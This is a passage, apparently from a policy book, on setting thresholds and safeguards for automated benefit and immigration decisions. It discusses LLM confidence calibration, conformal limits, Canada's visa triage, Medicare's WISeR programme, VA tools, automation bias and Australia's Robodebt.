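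A model trained on staff decisions, as Wisconsin's was, also learns the staff's mistakes. Many procedural denials in US food aid go to people who qualify, according to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of the programme's queues. Suppose 80% of claims from night-shift workers are valid, but staff refused a quarter of the valid ones because the claimants missed a daytime interview, and refused all the invalid ones. The records then show that 60% were approved, so the model gives the next such claim a score of 0.60 and looks perfectly calibrated against those records. In the example with perfect reviewers, a score of 0.80 would have had the claim approved at once, but at 0.60 it goes to a person, who may insist on another daytime interview.

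Asylum rulings are doubtful labels for a different reason. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) modelled judges' decisions using scores for partisanship and for how consistently the system had decided cases. To the extent that these factors drive rulings, a model trained on the rulings will reflect these factors in its estimates of who is a refugee.

Even a model trained on good labels gives wrong probabilities once the share of valid claims changes. Elkan gives a correction, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose an agency trained its model when 70% of claims were valid (odds of 7 to 3), and a wave of fraud has since cut this to 50% (even odds). The agency should then multiply the odds on every claim by 3/7. A score of 0.10 now means a probability of about 0.045 that the claim is valid, so to keep the real threshold at 0.10 the agency must require a score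 of about 0.21. If a recession instead brings in honest first-time applicants and raises the valid share to 90%, a score of 0.05 means a probability of about 0.17, and an agency that still requires a score of 0.10 will refuse claims it should approve.

The correction assumes that valid claims still look like earlier valid claims, and invalid claims like earlier invalid ones. This assumption is reasonable in many recessions but poor for organised fraud, because competent gangs copy the claims that were approved last time.

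### Confidence from a language model

A language model will score how likely a claim is to be valid, but the score may not be a reliable probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and got 79% right, but the gap varied with difficulty. On the hardest version of one task, predicting a person's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%. On easy questions, the models were not confident enough. An agency therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting nine points from each, because that would make the scores for easy claims less accurate and barely improve those for hard ones.

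Newer models have the same problem. For *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the correct legal holding from a list, and some of the lists did not contain it. The model picked a holding anyway in 60% of those cases, with an average confidence of 0.91. Discarding answers with a confidence below 0.90 reduced the number of wrong picks considerably, but the researchers needed cases with known answers to find that cut-off. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, so an agency cannot assume that the most capable model will give the most reliable probabilities.

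Long files probably make the problem worse. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) put 41 questions about invented financial documents to six leading models. They answered 83 to 89% correctly when given only the relevant documents and 68 to 81% when given the whole folder, and Sánchez reports that they expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A disability or asylum file is much more like the whole folder.

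The wording of the question also affects the score. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found that, given the same facts about people, chat-style models were overconfident on census-based predictions when they chose between options but had roughly no bias when they gave a number.

Still, these scores contain some information. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models declined to answer more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, in every combination of model and test. On one very hard exam, Gemini 3 Flash declined 23% of the questions it had got wrong and 7% of those it had got right. That difference is enough to help sort claims into queues, but much too weak to justify refusing someone.

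Telling a model that a wrongful denial is nine times as bad as a wrongful approval may not make it decide accordingly. In a similar test, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offered models one point for a right answer and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong one, and let them abstain without penalty. At a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure, but the models answered almost everything, even at extreme penalties. When the researchers applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, the results improved for all the models they tested on a hard exam. So an agency should keep the ratio out of the prompt, correct the score against claims whose validity it has established, and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

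Training can improve the scores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that the usual reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and doesn't penalise guesses, damages calibration. Adding a reward for accurate confidence improved calibration without much loss of accuracy. An agency would still have to check the result on its own claims.

### Limits with a guarantee

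Some recent work avoids probabilities altogether and sets a limit on how often the software may go wrong. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied a method called *conformal calibration* to email filters. A benefits agency could use it as follows. It collects claims that it knows are valid and has the software give each one a suspicion score. When a new claim arrives, the agency counts how many of the known valid claims look at least as suspicious. With *n* known valid claims, it calculates

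(1 + the number at least as suspicious) / (*n* + 1)

and stops the new claim only if the result is 0.01 or less. If new valid claims resemble the old ones, the software will stop at most 1% of valid claims on average. Of 7,000 valid claims, that is 70.

The guarantee can mean catching fewer bad emails. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores to all the emails, so there were few places to put a cut-off. When the researchers tuned a threshold in the usual way to stop 1% of legitimate emails, it stopped 4%. The conformal method brought this down to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o gave ten different scores, and its catch rate fell to 56.4%. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness produced finer scores and raised the catch rate to 73.2%, while still stopping under 1% of legitimate emails.

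If a system's error rate is above the allowed limit, it must leave some claims undecided, whatever cut-off the agency chooses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share. If the system makes mistakes in a fraction μ of all cases and may make them in only a fraction α of those it decides, it must leave at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases undecided. Software that is wrong 20% of the time and has a limit of 5% must therefore refer about 16% of claims to a person, even if its scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Real scores don't separate them perfectly, so an agency should expect to refer more.

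The guarantee also covers less than its name suggests:

- It holds on average. If the limit is 10%, the software can wrongly stop 2% of claims with familiar documents and 18% of claims with foreign ones, and still meet it when the two groups are the same size. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows that this follows from limiting the average and won't go away with more data. Calibrating each group separately helps, if the agency has enough known cases in each.
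- It depends on new cases resembling old ones. When Kotte set limits on one dataset and used them on another, the systems broke them in 14 of 16 trials.
- It is only as good as the labels. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, could guarantee that a model's judgements would agree with people's at a chosen rate. For an agency whose staff wrongly refuse night-shift workers, that would be a guarantee of doing the same.

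A limit of 1% doesn't replace the cost ratio either. It protects people with valid claims from the software, but the agency still has to decide whether 1% is too strict or too lax, and what to do with the claims that are stopped.

### Different costs for different people

So far the same ratio has applied to every claim, though a missed payment may harm one person much more than another. This is easy to fix in the formula. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, let all the costs depend on the person's circumstances, so the threshold varies too. A claimant with savings might have a ratio of 2 and a threshold of 0.33, while a patient who needs the money for medicine might have a ratio of 99 and a threshold of 0.01.

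This creates two practical problems. First, the agency must find out who has savings and who is ill, which means another form for people who already struggle with forms. Second, two people with equally strong evidence of the same entitlement would get different answers, which many laws don't allow. A few published ratios, one for each type of payment, would provide much of the benefit. An agency could also use need to decide whose claim a person reviews first, which raises fewer legal difficulties than using it to decide whose claim is approved.

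### Very high ratios, and paying before checking

A very high ratio is mainly a reason to stop software from refusing people. At a ratio of 99, an agency without reviewers approves any claim with at least a 1% chance of being valid, which is almost every claim when 70% are valid. Some readers will take this as proof that the ratio is unreasonable, but the result depends on having no reviewers. With reviewers, the software approves only claims at or above the upper end of the referral band, 1 − *r*/C_A, which doesn't depend on C_D. If *r* = 0.3, that threshold stays at 0.70 as the ratio rises from 9 to 99, while the lower end, below which the software refuses claims, falls from 0.033 to 0.003. A very high ratio therefore supports approving nearly everyone only when a check costs about as much as the wrongful approval it might prevent, or when no check can come in time.

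When the problem is the time a check takes, the agency can often pay first and check later. Suppose a benefit pays $800 a month for a year and a proper check takes two months. Approving an invalid claim outright costs $9,600, while paying it provisionally and stopping after the check costs $1,600. If 30% of claims are invalid, the average loss from paying provisionally is $480 a claim, but the 70% of claimants with valid claims don't go two months without money. Paying first is the better policy if those two months would do each of them more than about $690 worth of harm.

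This works for payments made in instalments to people the agency can identify, provided it carries out the checks. It doesn't work for a lump sum paid to a stolen identity, and it is dangerous for land because the new owner may sell or build before anyone looks at the old deed. The agency also has to say clearly that the payments are provisional, and write off those made to people who claimed in good faith.

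Budget rules may discourage all this. From October 2027, as Chohlas-Wood explains, US states whose food-aid payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits, so it includes mistakes that a state finds after paying first but leaves out wrongful refusals. A state that responds sensibly to this rule will behave as if its ratio were well below the one its legislators would choose.

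### When the threshold changes who applies

The rule treats the set of claims as fixed. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that this is the wrong way to choose a standard of proof for most lawsuits and prosecutions, because the standard matters mainly for how it changes people's behavior. If courts hold people liable on weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts but also discourage harmless ones, as when doctors avoid risky patients for fear of being sued. The best standard is the one at which deterring slightly more harm is no longer worth discouraging more harmless acts.

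Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, puts this as a formula. Take the number of times more often that harmful acts produce the evidence than harmless acts do. A court should impose liability when this exceeds

(harmless acts discouraged × loss from each) / (harmful acts deterred × gain from each),

where both numbers of acts are the effects of a small change in the standard. The share of defendants who actually did something harmful, on which the usual "more likely than not" test depends, doesn't appear. Raising the standard can even make the cases just above it less likely to involve harm, because people who no longer fear a mistaken verdict do more of the harmless things that look suspicious.

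Kaplow's objection applies to only some entitlement decisions. He separates liability from decisions that only govern the future, such as licensing a driver or approving a drug. For those he derives the same rule as the one at the start of this section, in different notation. Most entitlement claims are like licensing decisions, because a lower threshold for disability benefits doesn't cause anyone to develop multiple sclerosis, and a refusal isn't meant to punish the claimant. Accusations of fraud carry penalties and are in effect liability decisions, so his objection applies to them in full. Conditions about conduct, such as looking for work or having a good reason to leave a job, fall somewhere between.

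The threshold also affects who applies. Suppose an agency counts one wrongful denial as equal in harm to 11 wrongful approvals, and is considering a lower threshold that would approve another 100 of its existing claims, 9 of them valid. The change would prevent harm equal to 99 wrongful approvals and add 91 wrongful approvals, so it is just worthwhile. If the lower threshold also attracts 40 false claims that succeed, the added wrongful approvals rise to 131 and the change is a mistake. But if it also leads to ten successful claims from eligible people who had thought it hopeless to apply, the harm prevented rises to 209 and the change is worthwhile again. Agencies tend to worry about the extra false claims and forget the eligible people who hadn't applied, who have never appeared in their records.

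Either effect could be larger, and an agency can find out which only by changing the threshold for some claims and watching who applies. Until it has done so, the error-cost rule is a reasonable starting point for claims that depend on illness, age or past earnings, but it is less reliable for easily faked claims that pay quickly. The two settings also differ morally. A woman who meets the conditions for a pension is owed it because of her own circumstances, and refusing her to discourage strangers from lying punishes her for their conduct, when the agency could prosecute them instead.

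## Letting software approve while only people refuse

The more harm a wrongful denial does, the lower a claim's score should have to be before software refuses it. Some agencies and legislatures let software approve claims but never refuse them, however low the score. This stops a faulty program from refusing thousands of people overnight, but it protects claimants much less if the official who signs the refusal simply accepts the program's assessment.

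### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used software to sort visitor-visa applications since 2018, at first only those from China and India. IRCC (2022) announced in January 2022 that it would sort all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada this way. An application now goes through four steps.

1. One of three models reads the application. There is one for China, one for India and one for everywhere else.
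2. The model separates routine applications from the rest. A typical routine applicant is someone Canada has already approved for a visit in the past ten years.
3. If the application is routine, the software can approve the applicant's *eligibility*, meaning that she meets the conditions for a visit. An officer then decides whether she is *admissible*, which covers matters such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the eligibility finding.
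4. If the application isn't routine, the software assigns it to an officer according to its complexity, and the officer assesses all of it.

According to the department, the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal, and routine files take 87% less time to assess.

A separate tool searches past cases of confirmed misuse, such as forged documents, for patterns that suggest which new applications need verification. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, the department doesn't give the tool's output directly to the officers who decide applications.

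What the software may approve depends on the programme. It gives final approval to some electronic travel authorisations, which many visitors need instead of a visa. When a private group sponsors a refugee, the software can approve only the sponsor's part of a routine application, and an officer always assesses the refugee's part, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

The design protects applicants against the kind of failure that happened with MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system. If one of Canada's models had a serious fault, it would send qualified people to an officer unnecessarily or approve the eligibility of people who didn't meet the conditions, but it wouldn't refuse anyone.

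### Objections to the sorting

One objection is that some applicants may wait longer so that others can be served quickly. Whether they do depends on how the department uses the time it saves. Suppose 1,000 applications would each take an officer ten minutes, and 600 are routine. If the software cuts the work on those by 87%, the total falls from about 167 hours to 80. The same staff could then give everyone an answer sooner. If the department halved its staff, however, the other 400 applicants would gain nothing, and they would wait longer than before if officers did the routine files first. The briefing note says that complexity will always affect how long an application takes, and that the department's staff cuts are not linked to AI.

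A sorting tool can also delay claims. In 2020 the VA hired a technologist to help reduce waiting times, and he tested an AI tool that was supposed to cut three to five days from each claim. He analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool added five days on average and nine weeks to complicated claims (Santiago, 2026, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*). The VA withdrew the tool in July 2021 and removed him the same month. In September 2026 an appeals court revived his whistleblower case. The tool couldn't refuse anyone, so a count of automatic refusals would have missed these delays.

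Sorting may also bias officers toward refusal. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, argues that once a file is flagged as high-risk, officers tend to look for reasons to refuse it (New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports her view). The department replies that it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason for refusal.

This training is more demanding than it may seem. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants qualify, and the software approves 500 people, 490 of them correctly. Of the 500 left, 310 qualify, or 62%, compared with 80% of all applicants. An officer who knows this has some reason to be more doubtful about the remaining applicants. But the software sorted them using facts that are also in their files. If she marks an applicant down for being in the non-routine pile, and then again for having no travel history, she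 may be counting the same fact twice.

Ziaie Moayyed also points to internal figures that suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each application. This average is hard to interpret because it may combine very quick approvals with slower refusals. The department describes its reviews as thorough, and could settle much of the argument by publishing how long officers spend on refusals alone.

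Applicants have no formal way to challenge the sorting itself. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records her clients can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role. The department responds that it publishes impact assessments, gives refused applicants written reasons and lets them ask for reconsideration. Researchers at the University of Toronto compared one of those assessments with thousands of Reddit posts by applicants, and found people guessing at bank-balance thresholds from other people's results. The study shows that the published documents left these applicants with unanswered questions, but it can't show how common the confusion is, because people who post about a visa are probably unhappier than most.

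Officers can also treat applicants unfairly without software. In 2022 a parliamentary committee examined why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Nobody has published a comparable independent review of the sorting system.

A visitor visa is not an entitlement, and Canadian officers have wide discretion over who gets one. The Canadian system is therefore a useful example of the design, but we can't use it to learn how the design affects people who are legally owed something.

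### When one-way automation reduces wrongful denials

The running example roughly illustrates the effect on an entitlement. Process A, in which people decide all 10,000 claims, wrongly refuses 350 of the 7,000 valid ones. Suppose the agency introduces software that approves 6,000 valid claims and 100 invalid ones, and sends the other 3,900, of which 1,000 are valid, to staff. The staff still approve 10% of the invalid claims they see.

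| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Process A | 350 | 300 |
| One-way automation, staff refuse 5% of the valid claims they see | 50 | 390 |
| The same, but staff refuse 20% | 200 | 390 |
| The same, but staff refuse 35% | 350 | 390 |

The new process produces fewer wrongful denials than process A even if sorting makes the staff four times as likely to refuse a valid claim, because the software approves 6,000 people with valid claims without staff review.

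But this assumes that the staff's mistakes under process A were spread evenly. They may have come almost entirely from the 1,000 difficult claims, where the papers were foreign or the medical history was unusual. Staff would then already have been wrongly refusing 35% of those claims. The software would save time on the easy claims but prevent almost no wrongful denials, and any priming would cause more of them. An agency should therefore find out which valid claims its staff refuse before it promises that automatic approval will help.

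### Rules on who may refuse

Canada's ban on automatic refusal is a department policy. Section 186.1 of its immigration act allows automated systems to make decisions and doesn't limit them to approvals, so a future minister could probably drop the ban without going to Parliament.

California passed a similar ban, SB 1120, which has been in force since January 2025 and covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide. The software must also consider the patient's own clinical history and may not rely solely on group data. The word "delay" makes the law stricter than the Canadian policy, because an insurer could break it by using software to put a patient in a slow queue. Insurers generally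 read the law as allowing automatic approval, although the sentence about who decides necessity could be read to cover approvals too. The ban doesn't apply to refusals for other reasons, such as lapsed coverage, and the law sets no minimum time that the physician must spend on a case.

Texas bars anyone reviewing treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's rule comes closest to regulating how the person decides, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a director who agreed with the software had relied solely on it.

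Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act distinguishes between insurance decisions that favour the claimant and those that don't. European data-protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine. Section 37 makes an exception for insurance claims if the decision grants what the claimant asked for. A second exception lets insurers apply fixed fee schedules for medical treatment automatically even when they don't pay the full amount, but the claimant can then demand that a person review the decision.

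The US Congress, by contrast, wanted people to keep approving veterans' claims. The PACT Act of 2022, which extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, required the VA to plan its new systems around several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should continue to make the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits. Yet the VA's software for death benefits approves claims with no human involvement, and the plan the VA gave Congress didn't disclose this. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that the department ask its lawyers whether the plan complies with the act.

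Congress had some reason to want people involved in approvals. Inspectors estimated that at least 190 of the engine's roughly 8,100 grants in a year led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million, or about $14,000 each. In some cases the software hadn't verified that the claimant was eligible, or had granted a benefit for a death unrelated to military service. The checklist for reviewing automated decisions was also less rigorous than the one for staff decisions. But the total includes underpayments, and since the estimate is a minimum, at most about 98% of grants had no payment error. If the true figure is close to that, having a person approve every claim would catch few mistakes and delay benefits for every widow who qualifies. Checking a random sample thoroughly and correcting the rules would be cheaper, since a faulty rule produces the same error every time.

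### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare also requires a clinician to review every denial in a new programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which private companies use AI to help review doctors' requests for approval. People on Medicare are entitled to covered treatment that they need. Private insurers routinely require *prior authorisation*, which means getting approval before treatment, but traditional Medicare has never required it for most procedures, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to request approval for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators, if they want assurance that Medicare will pay.

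The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose services for the trial that it considers prone to fraud or of little value to patients. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste. Needless spinal injections can also hurt people. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials argue prior authorisation reduces fraud and contains costs, while some doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous".

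The main difference from Canada is that each company gets a share of the spending it averts, so it earns money from requests it denies and loses that payment if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also cuts payments to companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5 to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit.

Suppose a company earns $1,000 for each denial that stands, and correctly denies 400 requests, earning $400,000. If it also wrongly denies 100 valid requests and 12 of those patients win on appeal, 488 denials stand. Even after a 10% cut for poor quality, the company gets $439,200. If it instead wrongly denies only 20 and two win on appeal, the same cut leaves it with $376,200, less than it would have earned by making no mistakes. A penalty of this kind may therefore deter a small number of wrongful denials but leave a large number profitable.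 CMS also has stronger powers, including withholding payment altogether.

The figure of 12 appeals in 100 is realistic. Federal data on private Medicare plans for 2023 show that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior-authorisation denials and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. A payment rule based on successful appeals therefore leaves most denials unexamined. The success rate doesn't mean that four in five of all denials were wrong, because people tend to appeal their stronger cases.

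Records that EFF released in September 2026, about 1,000 pages in all, show that two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in WISeR's first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. CMS wants answers within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days, and doctors complained that their patients were in pain while they waited. The records also show an error in the other direction. Innovaccer, which covers Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was.

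Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. They include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes them:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
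- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all.
- Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters and showed "denial patterns that raise questions".
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its pay.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said the faults were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. Some of the requests will have been for exactly the treatments CMS wanted to stop, so the 20,000 denials can't all be counted as wrongful. The evidence of delay is stronger. In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

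In May the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, even though a clinician must review every denial. Opponents in Congress have so far failed to stop the programme, but the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Does the person who refuses really check?

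The VA doesn't pay anyone a share of the money it saves by refusing veterans. Its staff decide disability claims using a summary sheet from the Automated Decision Support tool. An official told Congress that if the sheet is incomplete, the employee can look for what is missing.

Jason Anderson, who used the tool as a claims rater until 2025, told The War Horse that it was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed or correct an error. His account shows that a careful rater can catch such mistakes, but that someone in more of a hurry could miss them.

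An earlier VA OIG audit, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), examined 60 automated claims for high blood pressure and found that more than a quarter had led to wrong decisions, Fox News reported. The tool had missed relevant evidence and recorded false evidence. The VA objected that the inspectors had studied a very early version of the tool. It has since made changes, and the inspectors accepted its progress in December 2025.

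Employees now have less time to catch whatever errors remain. VA staff described quotas and mandatory overtime in NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026). Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, said some employees have an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve." The article reports that the VA denied 35% of claims in the 2024 fiscal year, 38% in 2025 and 39% in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter it completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same quarter two years before but granted 9,000 fewer.

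These figures don't show that the tool caused the extra denials. The VA lost 2,400 claims processors in the same period, and the mix of claims may have changed. Debus was also describing other people's incentives as an outsider. The VA says its accuracy has risen, from a low of 79% of claims free of error in 2024 to about 83%. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs benefits audits for the VA's inspector general, told NOTUS that the department uses a limited list to check for errors and that her auditors find more.

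The best-documented failure of a human check at the VA didn't involve AI. A senior employee in Philadelphia, whose job was to review decisions before they went out, authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, 19 times the national average for the job. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) reports that the employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 for others in the same job. Inspectors examined 32 of these decisions and found errors in 27, though some were procedural and didn't affect the veteran's benefits. Colleagues elsewhere had raised concerns in 2023, but local managers defended the arrangement, under which this one employee contributed more than 35% of the office's target for completed claims each year.

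The employee still passed the VA's ordinary quality check, which looked at three of the employee's cases a month, or 108 of 85,300 over three years. If an official can approve colleagues' decisions this quickly, there is no reason to expect more care with decisions that software wrote.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

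| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. A radiologist can see from the image that a suggestion is wrong, but a benefits official reading a summary that leaves out a medical report may see no reason to disagree. She could therefore do worse unless she opens the file.

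A Dutch study of government decisions, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), had a more reassuring result. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In experiments with 605 and 904 members of the public and 1,345 civil servants, participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert.

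The two studies are compatible. The Dutch one compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person, so people may defer too much to both. The second experiment also found that members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The civil servants didn't do this. They took part shortly after the childcare-benefit scandal, and the researchers suspect that it had made them more alert to discrimination. This offers some hope that officials can learn to be sceptical.

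The VA once listed plans for another tool that would propose a disability rating for staff to approve. Staff would have been in much the same position as the radiologists, with an answer already on the screen. The VA told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely.

### Ways to make the check real

Written reasons are the cheapest remedy, and applicants need them anyway to challenge a refusal. But they don't prove that anyone thought about the case. Cassandra Fultz, who handles Canadian immigration cases, says she routinely sees refusals stating only that the purpose of a trip "is not consistent with a temporary stay". Paul Rushing, an army veteran, received a VA denial that discussed medical problems unrelated to his own, and he concluded that someone had copied it from another veteran's letter. A language model could now write a fluent, specific-looking explanation for any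 refusal in seconds. Agencies should require the official to name the condition the claimant failed to meet and the page of evidence that shows it, so that a supervisor can check whether the page supports the refusal.

Minimum review times are easy to enforce but easy to satisfy without reading anything. After the concerns about Philadelphia, a manager limited the employee to eight to ten authorisations an hour. That left six to eight minutes for each, well below the usual 21. The limit didn't ensure that the employee opened the documents, and the employee didn't always keep to it. Review time is more useful as a warning sign. If one official takes a quarter as long as everyone else, someone should find out which documents that official opens.

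An agency can also record how often staff disagree with the software. If staff never disagree over thousands of claims, either the software is very accurate or nobody is checking its output. VA OIG (2026) treats staff's power to override the VA's rating software as critical to accurate decisions and makes five recommendations for improving how it works. In response, the VA was testing a new dashboard that it planned to finish by the end of 2026.

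A stronger remedy is to have the official reach a view before seeing the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested versions of this idea on 199 people who were choosing ingredients to replace in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. People followed bad advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But they disliked the designs that worked best, so officials with quotas would probably look for ways around them.

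Reading the file first takes time, but in a one-way system officials need to do it only for claims the software hasn't approved. They don't need to know how the software sorted a claim, although receiving it suggests that the software didn't approve it. To make that less certain, the agency could send officials some claims that the software would have approved, unmarked among the others, but a few people with strong cases would then wait longer.

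The most direct protection is a second review of every refusal before it takes effect. Process A has 3,050 refusals to review, of which 350 are wrong. If the second reviewers are as accurate as the first and make their mistakes independently, they uphold 5% of the wrongful denials, leaving about 18. They also approve 10% of the 2,700 invalid claims that the first reviewers correctly refused, which adds 270 wrongful approvals. At $60 a review, the agency spends $183,000, or about $550 for each wrongful denial it prevents, and makes roughly one wrongful approval for each. This is well worth it for a disability pension or a cancer treatment, but may not be for a small one-off grant.

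The second reviewers won't be independent if they read the same bad summary or the first official's reasons. If this leads them to uphold half of the wrongful denials, 175 people still lose what they are owed. Reviewers should start from the original documents, and they need the time to do so. In a union-commissioned survey of the lawyers who review veterans' appeals, 93% said new quotas left them no time for a completely fresh review. An agency that can't review every refusal twice could start with refusals that would stop an income or a treatment someone already depends on.

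## Deciding who must prove what in automated benefits checks

A second review of a refusal works only if the file contains evidence to review. In many automated checks, the file contains only a data mismatch and an unanswered letter. The agency then applies a *default*, a rule set in advance for cases where evidence is missing or records conflict. The default puts the burden of proof on one side, and it can decide thousands of cases without anyone choosing a threshold.

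Suppose an agency finds 1,000 people whose records don't match and writes to all of them. 600 are entitled to their benefit and 400 are not. Among those entitled, 30% don't reply, because they have moved, are ill or can't find the papers. Among those not entitled, 60% don't reply. The agency hears nothing from 420 people, of whom 180 are entitled. If it stops all 420 payments, it treats a 43% chance of being entitled as too low to keep paying, even though it never scored anyone. This makes sense only if a wrongful denial is less than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful approval. If a wrongful denial is 9 times as bad, the threshold for paying is a 0.10 chance of being entitled, and the agency should keep paying all 420 until it knows more.

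Few agencies know what share of the people who don't reply are entitled to benefits. An agency could find out fairly cheaply by phoning or visiting a sample of them.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earned each fortnight, and recipients report that figure themselves. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government looked for past overpayments by comparing these reports with tax records, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the scheme turned mismatches into debts.

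1. The benefits agency obtained the tax office's figure for a person's wages over a longer period.
2. Its software divided the wages equally among the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what she had reported.
3. If she seemed to have received too much, the system automatically sent a letter asking her to confirm or update her income by a deadline.
4. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, the software assumed that she had earned the average amount in every fortnight.
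5. It then calculated a debt. The government could collect this from her tax refund, her bank account or her later benefits.

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, $13,000 in all, then lost her job and drew benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaged over the whole year, her wages come to $500 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $500 each time she reported. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, each payment looks $200 too high and her supposed debt is $2,600. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later royal commission, explained in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

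The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It argued in court that some of these people had been overpaid. That may be true, since averaging income couldn't establish what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. The totals therefore show how much the government claimed without proper evidence, and people may have owed some of that money.

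The ombudsman examined the system in 2017 and found that it matched data well and could calculate debts accurately, according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). This is compatible with what happened later, because most of the harm came from the rule for people who didn't send all their payslips. When a person did send them all, the software had the information it needed to calculate the debt correctly.

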